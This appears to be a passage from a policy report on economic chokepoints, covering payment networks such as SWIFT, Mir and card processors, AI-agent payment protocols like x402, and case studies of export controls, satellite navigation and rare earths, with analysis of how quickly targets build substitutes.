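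A foreign bank that accepts cards from Mir, Russia's payment network, risks losing far more than it gains. Suppose it earns $5 million a year from Mir cards and $500 million from business that depends on access to dollars. It should drop Mir if it thinks accepting the cards creates more than a 1 per cent chance each year of losing that access. Russia can order its own banks to accept Mir, but it can't offer a bank in Istanbul anything as valuable as access to dollars or threaten it with a comparable loss.

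### Banks cut off from SWIFT

SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks in March 2012 to comply with an EU law. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half by 2013, but the EU had also stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States was threatening other buyers, so SWIFT's effect can't be isolated. SWIFT reconnected the banks in 2016 after the nuclear deal, yet large European banks still refused most Iranian business because they feared American fines. In 2018 the United States restored its sanctions despite EU opposition, and SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again.

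Russia's experience suggests that access to dollars matters more than access to bank messaging. SWIFT cut off seven Russian banks in March 2022 and the largest, Sberbank, in June. But other Russian banks stayed connected, partly so that Europe could pay for gas, and high energy prices gave Russia a record trade surplus that year. In December 2023 the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry. Chinese banks began to delay and return Russian payments, and China's exports to Russia were about 16 per cent lower in March 2024 than a year earlier. By then the two countries were settling most of their trade in yuan and roubles, so the Chinese banks were protecting their dollar business with other countries.

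#### China's CIPS

China opened its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) in 2015. Unlike SWIFT, which only carries messages, CIPS settles payments in yuan, but many of its members still use SWIFT messages to reach it. CIPS handled about 80 trillion yuan in 2021 and 175 trillion in 2024. The 2024 total is roughly $97 billion per working day, while CHIPS handles about $1.8 trillion, nearly 19 times as much.

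CIPS therefore gives China a working way to make payments in yuan if SWIFT cuts it off. It is less useful to a bank that wants to do business with both Russia and the United States, as the events of 2024 showed. It would be a fuller substitute for the dollar system if foreign companies wanted to hold much more yuan, but China's limits on moving money in and out of the country discourage that.

| System | At home | Across borders |
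|---|---|---|
| Mir (Russia) | More than half of card payments in 2023 | Accepted in few countries |
| CIPS (China) | Other systems handle domestic payments | 175 trillion yuan in 2024, far behind the dollar |
| Pix (Brazil) | About 64 billion payments in 2024 | Little use |
| UPI (India) | 20 billion payments in August 2025 | Some shops in a few countries |

Pix and UPI are instant-payment systems, which move money between bank accounts in seconds without a card network. Brazil's central bank launched Pix in 2020 and required every institution with more than 500,000 customer accounts to join, so it reached most of the country's bank customers at once. By 2024 Brazilians used Pix more often than all their cards combined. Brazilian sellers who lose card processing can still use Pix within Brazil, but they depend on rules that the central bank can change.

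### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai sells a currency, Buzz, that users spend on generating pictures. On 20 May 2025 the company announced that its card processor would stop handling its payments on 23 May. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) reports that the processor stopped a day early without warning. Users could no longer buy Buzz or start memberships by card.

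Civitai attributed that week's ban on models of real people partly to new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so the processor was not solely responsible. A second site, Tensor.Art, also blamed payment processors when it restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

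Civitai survived the cut-off of its card payments. It planned to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week. In October, Civitai (2025) announced that Civitai Green, its site for non-sexual content, had become a separate business with card payments. The cut-off made Civitai separate its sexual content from its card income, but the original site kept that content.

### Steam and itch.io

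Two video game shops came under similar pressure that summer. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, wrote to PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and other payment companies on 11 July about games with themes of rape and incest. Valve's large shop, Steam, banned "certain kinds of adult content" on 15 July, and its small rival itch.io hid every adult game from its listings on 23 July, according to 404 Media.

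Mastercard denied responsibility, saying in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve gave a different account in PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down*. It said it had asked to speak to Mastercard, which dealt only with the processors and their banks. Valve said it told the processors that it tried to sell any legal game, but they rejected this and cited Rule 5.12.7.

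Both accounts could be literally true, because a processor could fear Mastercard's rule even if Mastercard had not judged any game. But the rule covers much more than unlawful sales, so Mastercard's claim to allow every lawful purchase does not match its rulebook.

*Update on NSFW content* (2025) explains that itch.io hid all its NSFW content during a review because the shop has more than two million pages and could not trust sellers' labels. Itch.io depended on PayPal and Stripe to take money and pay creators, and as a small company it had "limited ability" to resist. Valve, which is far larger, resisted with no more success. The list of banned themes that itch.io then published included legal content, as PC Gamer's *Itch.io releases list of the adult content* reported.

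| Case | Who made the decision | Basis | What the business could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks | PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and banks | Terms against illegal activity, without a conviction | Its agent won a contract case after two years |
| Civitai | Its card processor | Apparently its sexual content | Find another processor or change the site |
| Steam | Valve, after its processors objected | Mastercard's rule on its reputation | Argue with the processors, who refused |
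| itch.io | Its own managers, to keep PayPal and Stripe | Processors' policies, which it found vague | Wait for their decisions |

### Whom a payment rule reaches

These cases involve businesses or groups that needed money from many members of the public, and an AI company in the same position is just as exposed. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that about 70 per cent of OpenAI's revenue came from individual subscribers. Most of them presumably pay by card or through an app store, which has its own payment rules. A company that sells to businesses can invoice them and accept bank transfers, so losing card payments would harm it less.

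Card networks have little power over developers with other sources of money. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer funds DeepSeek, which gives away its models. An American start-up with $1 billion from investors that spends $20 million a month could operate for about four years without any sales. States can fund their own laboratories directly. To affect these developers through finance, a government would have to stop their investors or cut off the banks that pay their suppliers. Sanctions and dollar clearing can do that much better than a card-network rule such as Rule 5.12.7.

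Payment companies also seem more willing to act against small sites than against large ones. During the Grok scandal, for example, X kept its image tools available to paying users. Mastercard's rule explicitly covers sexual exploitation of a minor and non-consensual sexual images, yet neither Visa nor Mastercard publicly cut off X. They may have applied pressure privately, as Apple did.

### Whether card networks should make such rules

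The case for private rules is that they work quickly and across borders. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after The New York Times reported that it hosted videos of rape and child abuse. Within days the site had removed most of its videos, because it could not verify who had uploaded them. Courts in several countries would have taken years to achieve as much. Card companies also have a legitimate interest in preventing fraud. According to the credit-reporting company Equifax, Mastercard has required acquirers since July 2026 to start investigating within 72 hours when a shop shows signs of being a scam, and to cut the shop off if they confirm that it is one.

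The objection is that nobody is accountable for the decision. The rule covers "any other material that the Corporation deems unacceptable to sell", so a shop cannot know in advance what is allowed. Mastercard reserves the sole right to interpret its rules. Only its member institutions can ask for a review of a penalty. They have 30 days and may have to pay $500, and a Mastercard executive decides. The shop has no part in this review and can only argue with a processor. The processor can say it is following Mastercard's rule, while Mastercard says it never asked for anything.

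Speed is a good argument for stopping payments while someone investigates evidence of a serious crime, but not for permanently banning legal games without a hearing. Mastercard could answer much of the objection by publishing narrower rules and letting shops appeal to someone outside the company. The networks would still have more power over legal speech than many people want, but governments could at least see how the networks used it.

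### Stablecoins as a way out

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. People can send stablecoins over a blockchain without using a card network or SWIFT, which makes them attractive to sites like Civitai and to companies under sanctions.

Stablecoins shift control over payments from banks and card networks to the companies that issue the tokens. Circle, the American company behind the stablecoin USDC, froze tokens worth about $75,000 in August 2022 because they were in accounts linked to Tornado Cash, a service under US sanctions. In March 2025 its competitor Tether froze about $28 million at Garantex, a Russian exchange. A US stablecoin law that Congress passed that July requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to. An issuer can therefore freeze the tokens in a particular account, but it usually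 cannot tell what the owner is buying.

Card networks are also adopting stablecoins. Mastercard and the American bank SoFi began using them in September 2026 to settle SoFi card payments, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard and SoFi Bring Stablecoin Settlement to Cards* (2026). Shops that accept those cards are still subject to Mastercard's rules.

### How AI agents pay

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person or company, now buy things. Many of their purchases are too small for cards. A typical online card fee is 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents, so the fee on a five-cent payment would be about six times the payment.

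Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, launched a protocol called x402 in May 2025 to make such payments practical. It is named after 402, a web status code that engineers reserved for payments in the 1990s. When an agent requests a paid service, the server replies with the code, a price and an address. The agent's wallet signs a payment, usually in USDC, and the server then provides the service. The agent needs no account and no human approval for each purchase.

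The main competitors do somewhat different jobs:

| Protocol | Main backers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | Coinbase, then the Linux Foundation | Pays for a single request |
| Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) | Stripe and Tempo | Pays by stablecoin or ordinary money |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google and Shopify | Finds products and handles shopping |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe | Began with purchases inside ChatGPT |

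#### How much agents spend

A study by Visa and the data firm Artemis excluded test payments and trades that people made with themselves to inflate the numbers. Later counts were larger but may include both. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million agent payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) gives totals for x402 on all blockchains, and EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) describes a separate study of Base.

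| What the count covers | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 to 21 April 2026, adjusted (Visa) | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| x402 on all blockchains to September 2026 (FintecDaily) | Over 165 million | Over $50 million | About 30 cents |
| Base only (EconoTimes) | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| MPP, first weeks from March 2026 (Visa) | About 115,000 | About $25,000 | 22 cents |

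The number of payments is large, but their total value is small. Visa's customers spend more than $13 trillion a year, so its network handles $50 million about every two minutes. The Base study also warns that its data do not establish what the payers intended, and blockchain records cannot show whether a seller delivered anything.

According to FintecDaily, agents spend more on using AI models than on anything else, and US wallets account for 88 per cent of those payments. These payments could weaken identity checks on AI use, because a seller that accepts x402 can serve an agent without learning who is behind it, unless the law or the seller's own policy requires it to ask.

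Consumer shopping has been slower to catch on. The research firm Forrester found that few Americans used OpenAI's Instant Checkout between its launch and its withdrawal. In March 2026, OpenAI narrowed its protocol to helping users find products, according to the industry group AAIF. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) quotes Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, as saying in October that new personal agents from Meta and OpenAI had brought "a bit of a turning point". Lambert sells tools for such purchases, so sales figures would be better evidence.

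#### Whether agents will settle on one standard

The market for very small payments seems to be tipping towards x402. In July 2026, American Express, Mastercard, Visa and Stripe joined the foundation that maintains it (Dautner, 2026, *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project*). Mastercard has since built its own agent tool on x402. The comparison with MPP is unfair because the available figures for MPP cover only its first weeks.

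No protocol for shopping through AI agents has clearly won. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) argues that none probably will, because the protocols do different jobs and shops can combine them. This is plausible, since software can easily support several protocols. But if most shoppers came to use Google's or OpenAI's agent, that company could favour its own protocol.

Control over x402 payments lies in the stablecoin they use, and the protocol itself would not be a chokepoint even if it displaced every rival. It is open source, so its foundation cannot stop anyone from using it, and it can carry card payments as well as stablecoins. SUN MEDIA's *AI代理耗費五千萬美元加密貨幣* (2026), from a Taiwanese news service, reports that 99 per cent of x402 payments use USDC. Circle, which issues USDC, could therefore freeze nearly any agent's funds, at least until agents switched to another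 stablecoin. Switching takes little more than a change of settings if sellers accept the other stablecoin.

### The six questions applied to payments

1. The value of a payment system depends almost entirely on who else uses it. A perfect copy of Visa or SWIFT would be useless until shops or banks joined.

2. Shops can accept several cards and banks can join CIPS while keeping SWIFT. This protects a shop less than one might expect, because the same acquirer often handles all its cards. No gateway gives a bank under US sanctions ordinary access to dollars.

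3. A government can move its domestic payments by ordering its banks to join a national system. No government commands enough foreign banks to do the same across borders.

4. A national card system costs little by a state's standards and takes a few years to build. Replacing the dollar would require companies and banks around the world to hold another currency, which would probably take decades.

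5. A card network can cut off a business within days. It sees the seller, the type of business and the amount, but usually not what the customer bought, so it relies on acquirers and complaints. Banks that clear dollars see who is paying whom, and can refuse.

6. The United States governs Visa, Mastercard, Circle and the dollar-clearing banks. SWIFT answers to Belgian and EU law, although it gave way to American pressure over Iran. Russia controls Mir, China controls CIPS, and the central banks of Brazil and India set the rules for Pix and UPI.

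## Whether using a chokepoint destroys it

The card cut-offs of 2014 led Russia to build a processor that ended Visa and Mastercard's leverage inside the country. Critics of export controls think coercion usually ends this way, because it drives users to build substitutes. CEPA's *H200*, an article from a Washington think tank, gives the example of Turkey, which developed its own military drones after the United States refused to sell it any. ASML argues much the same about Chinese lithography machines. To judge the claim, we need to know how much sooner the coercion brought the substitute, and what the controlling government gained before then.

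### Why a controller might hold back

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, work out the economics with a model of financial services. One country, the hegemon, runs a service with network effects among the world's banks. Every other country has a home alternative that only its own banks can use. Events follow a fixed order:

1. Each government taxes, subsidises or restricts its banks' use of the two services, and cannot change these policies later.
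2. The hegemon tells each foreign bank to pay a sum and use the services as it asks, or lose access.
3. The banks accept or refuse, and then do business.

A bank accepts the hegemon's demand if V − T ≥ V₀, where V is its profit with access, T is the payment, and V₀ is its profit with only the home alternative. The hegemon therefore demands T = V − V₀, which leaves the bank with V₀ whether it accepts or refuses. The bank's government can foresee this, so it tries to make V₀ as large as possible.

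Suppose a bank earns 100 with the hegemon's service. The home alternative would earn it 60 if most of the country's other banks used the hegemon's service, and 75 if they all used the home one. If the government allows the hegemon's service, the hegemon takes 40 and leaves the bank with 60, the same as it would earn by switching alone. If the government bans the service, the bank keeps 75 and the hegemon gets nothing. Every government reasons the same way, so the world splits into national systems. In the model, this leaves every country worse off than if no country could coerce another.

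The hegemon can do better by promising in advance to take less. If it takes only 10, the bank keeps 90, the government has no reason to ban the service, and the hegemon earns 10 instead of nothing. But the promise must be binding, because once the banks depend on the service, the hegemon would gain by taking 40. Clayton and colleagues think international organisations can make such a promise binding. ICANN showed similar restraint when it refused to delete .ru.

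The model also implies that a little diversification can greatly reduce a controller's power. In the type of production function the economists use, losing a supplier with a share s of spending on an input multiplies the input's cost by (1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1)), if other prices stay the same. Here ε measures how easily buyers can substitute one supplier for another, and the table uses ε = 3.

| Controller's share | Cost of the input after a cut-off |
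|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.4 times |
| 85% | 2.6 times |
| 95% | 4.5 times |

Reducing the share from 95 to 85 per cent therefore helps a buyer far more than reducing it from 50 to 40 per cent.

The complete split into national systems depends on strong assumptions: there is one hegemon, it can take the whole gain from access, and the other countries are identical. The economists call this result extreme and find only a tendency towards fragmentation in their general version. *Economic Power in International Trade*, a 2026 paper that measures countries' dependence on one another, notes that the economists do not explain where in the trade network the hegemon's power comes from.

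Two other assumptions matter more for AI hardware. Every country in the model already has a home alternative, while China had no EUV machine to switch to in 2019 and still has none that prints chips. The model's hegemon also wants payments or concessions, so it prefers its customers to stay. Washington's 25 per cent share of H200 sales fits this, but most chip controls are meant to keep chips away from China, so using them sparingly would defeat their purpose. The model explains why a threatened country prepares to leave but does not predict how many years it will need.

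### American satellites after 1999

In 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Congress had ordered the change after American companies helped investigate failed Chinese rocket launches. A European satellite with a controlled American part then needed US permission to launch on a Chinese rocket.

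American manufacturers then lost business. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) put the US share of satellite manufacturing revenue at 63 per cent in 1996–98 and 42 per cent in 2002–06. The French company Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*. In 2002 Alcatel began to advertise satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts covered by the arms rules. A Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005.

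The evidence that the arms rules caused the fall in the US share is weaker than it looks. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, points out that the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. Much of the early fall therefore came from satellites ordered before the rules changed. The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s also hurt American companies badly. By 2013 the US share had reached 69 per cent, higher than before the change, although the arms rules still applied. In Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), a former US export control official had called the lost share "permanently lost".

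The "ITAR-free" substitute was also less independent than its name implied. In August 2013 Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, said that American suppliers had misclassified parts since about 2000. SpaceNews concluded that the "ITAR-free" exports had probably never complied with US law. The company had already dropped the product line.

Hoffner's figures undermine the claim that the rules ruined the American industry, but the rules did encourage others to find substitutes for American technology. The European Space Agency paid for some replacement parts, and China developed its own communications satellite, which it had sold to Nigeria and Venezuela by early 2006. *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes from the satellite case that export controls can delay a determined rival but seldom stop it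 for good, and that they work best when suppliers are concentrated in a few places.

### Satellite navigation

The United States lets anyone use its Global Positioning System (GPS) for free, but its armed forces control the signal. Until May 2000 they deliberately reduced its accuracy for civilians to about 100 metres. China and the European Union have since built complete systems of their own, BeiDou and Galileo.

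Chinese accounts trace BeiDou to American coercion but disagree about which incident prompted the project. The South China Morning Post's *After 30 years China's BeiDou GPS rival will world enter its orbit* links BeiDou to a 1993 incident in which the Chinese ship Yinhe reportedly lost its GPS signal after the United States wrongly suspected it of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* cites a retired Chinese officer who blamed an episode during the 1996 Taiwan Strait missile crisis.

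According to Beijing Review's *The Hot Zone* (2009), a plan for a Chinese system dates from 1983, and the government approved the programme in 1994, so neither incident can have given China the idea. The 1996 episode may have persuaded Beijing to spend more on the programme. BeiDou began serving the Asia-Pacific region in 2012 and the whole world in 2020.

Europe approved its Galileo satellite navigation system in 2002, even though the United States had never cut off its access to GPS and had stopped degrading the civilian signal two years earlier. Europe probably went ahead because the United States could always change its mind. Galileo's first services began in December 2016.

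A staff report for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2017) notes that China had spent billions of dollars on satellite navigation, which it could already get free from GPS. That spending makes sense only as insurance against losing GPS or as support for Chinese industry. GPS has kept its users because an ordinary phone now receives signals from several systems at once. But the United States has lost much of its power to deny other countries navigation, and GPS's market share would not show that loss.

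### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets used in electric motors, including the motors that position wafers in lithography machines. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with Japanese patrol boats, and Japanese importers soon reported that China had stopped their shipments. China denied imposing an embargo, and researchers who later studied the trade data have questioned whether there was one. China had already cut its export quota for the year by about 40 per cent, which helps explain the shortage.

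China then mined about 97 per cent of the world's rare earths, and some prices rose roughly tenfold by mid-2011. Japan responded by providing $250 million to Lynas, an Australian company that had begun mining before the dispute. Lynas started production at a refinery in Malaysia in 2013. An American company, Molycorp, reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, but prices collapsed and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015.

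China's share of rare-earth mining fell to just under 60 per cent by 2020, then rose to about 70 per cent by 2024. Japan reduced its reliance on Chinese supplies from about 90 to about 60 per cent. Under the formula above with ε = 3, that means a complete cut-off would multiply Japan's costs by 1.6 instead of 3.2. The diversification was mainly in the lighter metals. Almost all refining of the heavier ones, which help magnets withstand heat, stayed in China until Lynas produced its first dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025.

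#### Ore is more widely spread than refining

Akimitsu measured concentration in mineral processing with the same index as for chips. He counts one dominant country in each case, so the square root of the index gives that country's approximate share.

| Stage | HHI | Approximate share of the leading country |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | about 9,800 | 99% |
| Graphite processing | 8,649 | 93% |
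| Rare-earth processing | 8,100 | 90% |
| Cobalt refining | 6,241 | 79% |

He then found that, for every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves in the ground are less concentrated than the refining. China has about half of the world's reported rare-earth reserves, for example, which adds only about 2,500 to the index. Gallium has no reported reserves because it is a trace by-product of aluminium ore, which many countries have. Akimitsu concludes that the concentration comes from investment in processing, so other governments could rebuild the capacity elsewhere.

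Besides ore, a new rare-earth refinery needs skilled engineers, somewhere to put toxic waste, and prices high enough to stay in business. China has restricted exports of rare-earth processing technology since 2023. In July 2025 the US Defense Department addressed the price problem by guaranteeing MP Materials, which now runs the Mountain Pass mine, at least $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years, when the market price was around $60. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper on Hungary's battery industry, describes the general trade-off, in which a second source provides security but reduces efficiency.

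### China's counter-threat

China controls these minerals, so it can answer a chip restriction with a restriction of its own. It has answered chip restrictions or broader trade measures this way at least four times.

| Date | American or allied measure | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Dutch licences for the better DUV machines | Licences for gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | US limits on high-bandwidth memory | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States |
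| April 2025 | US tariffs | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets made with them |
| October 2025 | US restrictions on companies majority-owned by listed firms | Licences for foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths |

The 2024 ban came one day after the American rule. Some shipments got around it, as happens with chip controls. Reuters found in 2025 that large amounts of antimony were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico.

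The April 2025 licences did more damage. China's magnet exports in May were 74 per cent lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week. In July the United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed in May. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip were also part of the agreement over magnets.

In October China announced rules modelled on American ones. A foreign product with as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare-earth content by value could need a Chinese licence, and officials would examine uses in advanced chips case by case. President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks later he met President Xi in South Korea, and each side agreed to suspend its newest restrictions for a year.

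China thus met the conditions for usable leverage that Dylan found the Dutch could not meet, mainly because it could endure the American response. But the threat has won only limited concessions. Washington kept its ban on EUV machines and continued to tighten other chip controls, as the November 2026 foundry rule showed. The threat has also led the American government to fund China's competitors, as the theory would predict.

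### What Beijing had planned already

Supporters of chip controls reply that China was going to build substitutes anyway, and the dates support them. China published a national plan for its chip industry in June 2014 and opened a state investment fund that September, eventually worth about 139 billion yuan. In May 2015 it announced "Made in China 2025", a programme to replace foreign technology in ten industries. Congress did not pass the current US export control law until August 2018, and the US restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019.

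The effort grew after the restrictions began. A second fund in 2019 had 204 billion yuan, and a third in 2024 had 344 billion. Some of that increase would probably have happened without the restrictions, since chips had become more expensive to develop and more important to the economy.

The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than that of the Chinese state. Huawei kept using TSMC until the controls cut it off in 2020, even though the government had been encouraging companies to buy from Chinese suppliers for six years. SMIC then gained a large customer that would accept high costs. A ban on ASML's machines would similarly send buyers to a Chinese manufacturer.

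### What a delay is worth

A controller may reasonably use leverage that it expects to lose. CEPA's *Export Controls* quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as saying that the American aim was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Delaying China by a few years serves that aim even if China catches up later, especially if the most important developments in AI come during those years.

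A 2023 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) on the October 2022 chip controls argued that the United States should have kept China dependent on American chips and saved the power to cut off the supply for when it was needed. Sim and colleagues likewise advise governments to keep chokepoints as a deterrent and not use them routinely.

An invented example illustrates the choice between using leverage now and saving it for a crisis. Suppose the target is working on a substitute either way, and leverage lasts seven years if a government uses it now and 12 if it waits. If each year of ordinary denial is worth 1 unit, using the leverage now brings 7 units. If a serious crisis has a 5 per cent chance of starting in any year, the chance of at least one in 12 years is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. Waiting is then better only if the leverage would be worth more than about 15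 units in a crisis. A threat that could prevent a war might easily be worth that much. Waiting looks much worse if the target would have its substitute in eight years anyway, and Beijing's early plans make it risky to assume that China would have stayed dependent.

### Refusing, attaching conditions and watching

Users have the strongest reason to leave a chokepoint when its controller denies them access, because they then lose nothing by leaving. SWIFT is a useful comparison because the United States and its allies have both monitored it and threatened to deny access to it. The US Treasury began collecting SWIFT records after the attacks of September 2001, and newspapers revealed this in 2006. Europeans protested, SWIFT stopped storing European messages in the United States, and the EU negotiated limits on the searches, but banks kept using the network. In 2014, however, the threat of disconnection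 alone led Russia to start building its own messaging system.

Cloud computing provides similar evidence. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how extensively US intelligence collected data from American internet companies. Yet the combined market share of European and other allied cloud providers fell from about 26 per cent in 2017 to 10 per cent, according to Sim and colleagues. Most customers evidently minded the surveillance less than the cost of switching providers.

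Slow or unpredictable conditions can drive users away almost as effectively as refusal. The Air Force Research Laboratory found that the State Department rejected fewer than 1 per cent of space companies' licence applications from 2003 to 2006, yet the companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales, mainly because of long waits. At 8 per cent interest, an operator with $300 million tied up in a satellite loses $2 million for every month of delay, which can be more than an American part is worth. An executive at the satellite supplier Com Dev said in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) that such delays had led the company to buy less from the United States.

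Refusing access also reduces what a controller can observe. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) warned that strict controls led foreign buyers to avoid American parts, and that the United States then knew less about other countries' space programmes. A rule that only requires chip buyers or cloud customers to identify themselves should therefore last longer than a ban, provided officials process the paperwork quickly. But SWIFT and the cloud are only two cases, and network effects or high switching costs would have kept many of their users anyway.

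### How long the substitutes took

| Substitute | First use of the leverage | First working substitute | Years | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European "ITAR-free" satellites | 1999 | 2005 | 6 | They still contained controlled American parts |
| BeiDou | 1996, or 1993 | 2012 (regional), 2020 (global) | 16 to 27 | The plan dates from 1983 |
| Light rare earths from Lynas | 2010 | 2013 | 3 | Lynas was already mining |
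| Heavy rare earths from Lynas | 2010 | 2025 | 15 | The first amounts were small |

Galileo took more than 14 years from approval to first services, but it has no place in the table because no cut-off preceded it.

The range of three to 27 years is too wide to forecast how long a chip control will last. It also depends on what counts as a working substitute. If Japan's standard in 2010 had been complete independence from China, it still would not have met it. Two of the four substitutes arrived within ten years. Even if the cases were independent and drawn at random, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that arrive within ten years would run from 7 to 93 per cent. But both rare-earth cases began with the same dispute, so they are not independent, and the sample is not random because people remember these industries partly because substitutes appeared. Such lists seldom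 include cases in which the target gave up or is still trying, as China is with EUV, so the recorded times probably understate how long substitution takes.
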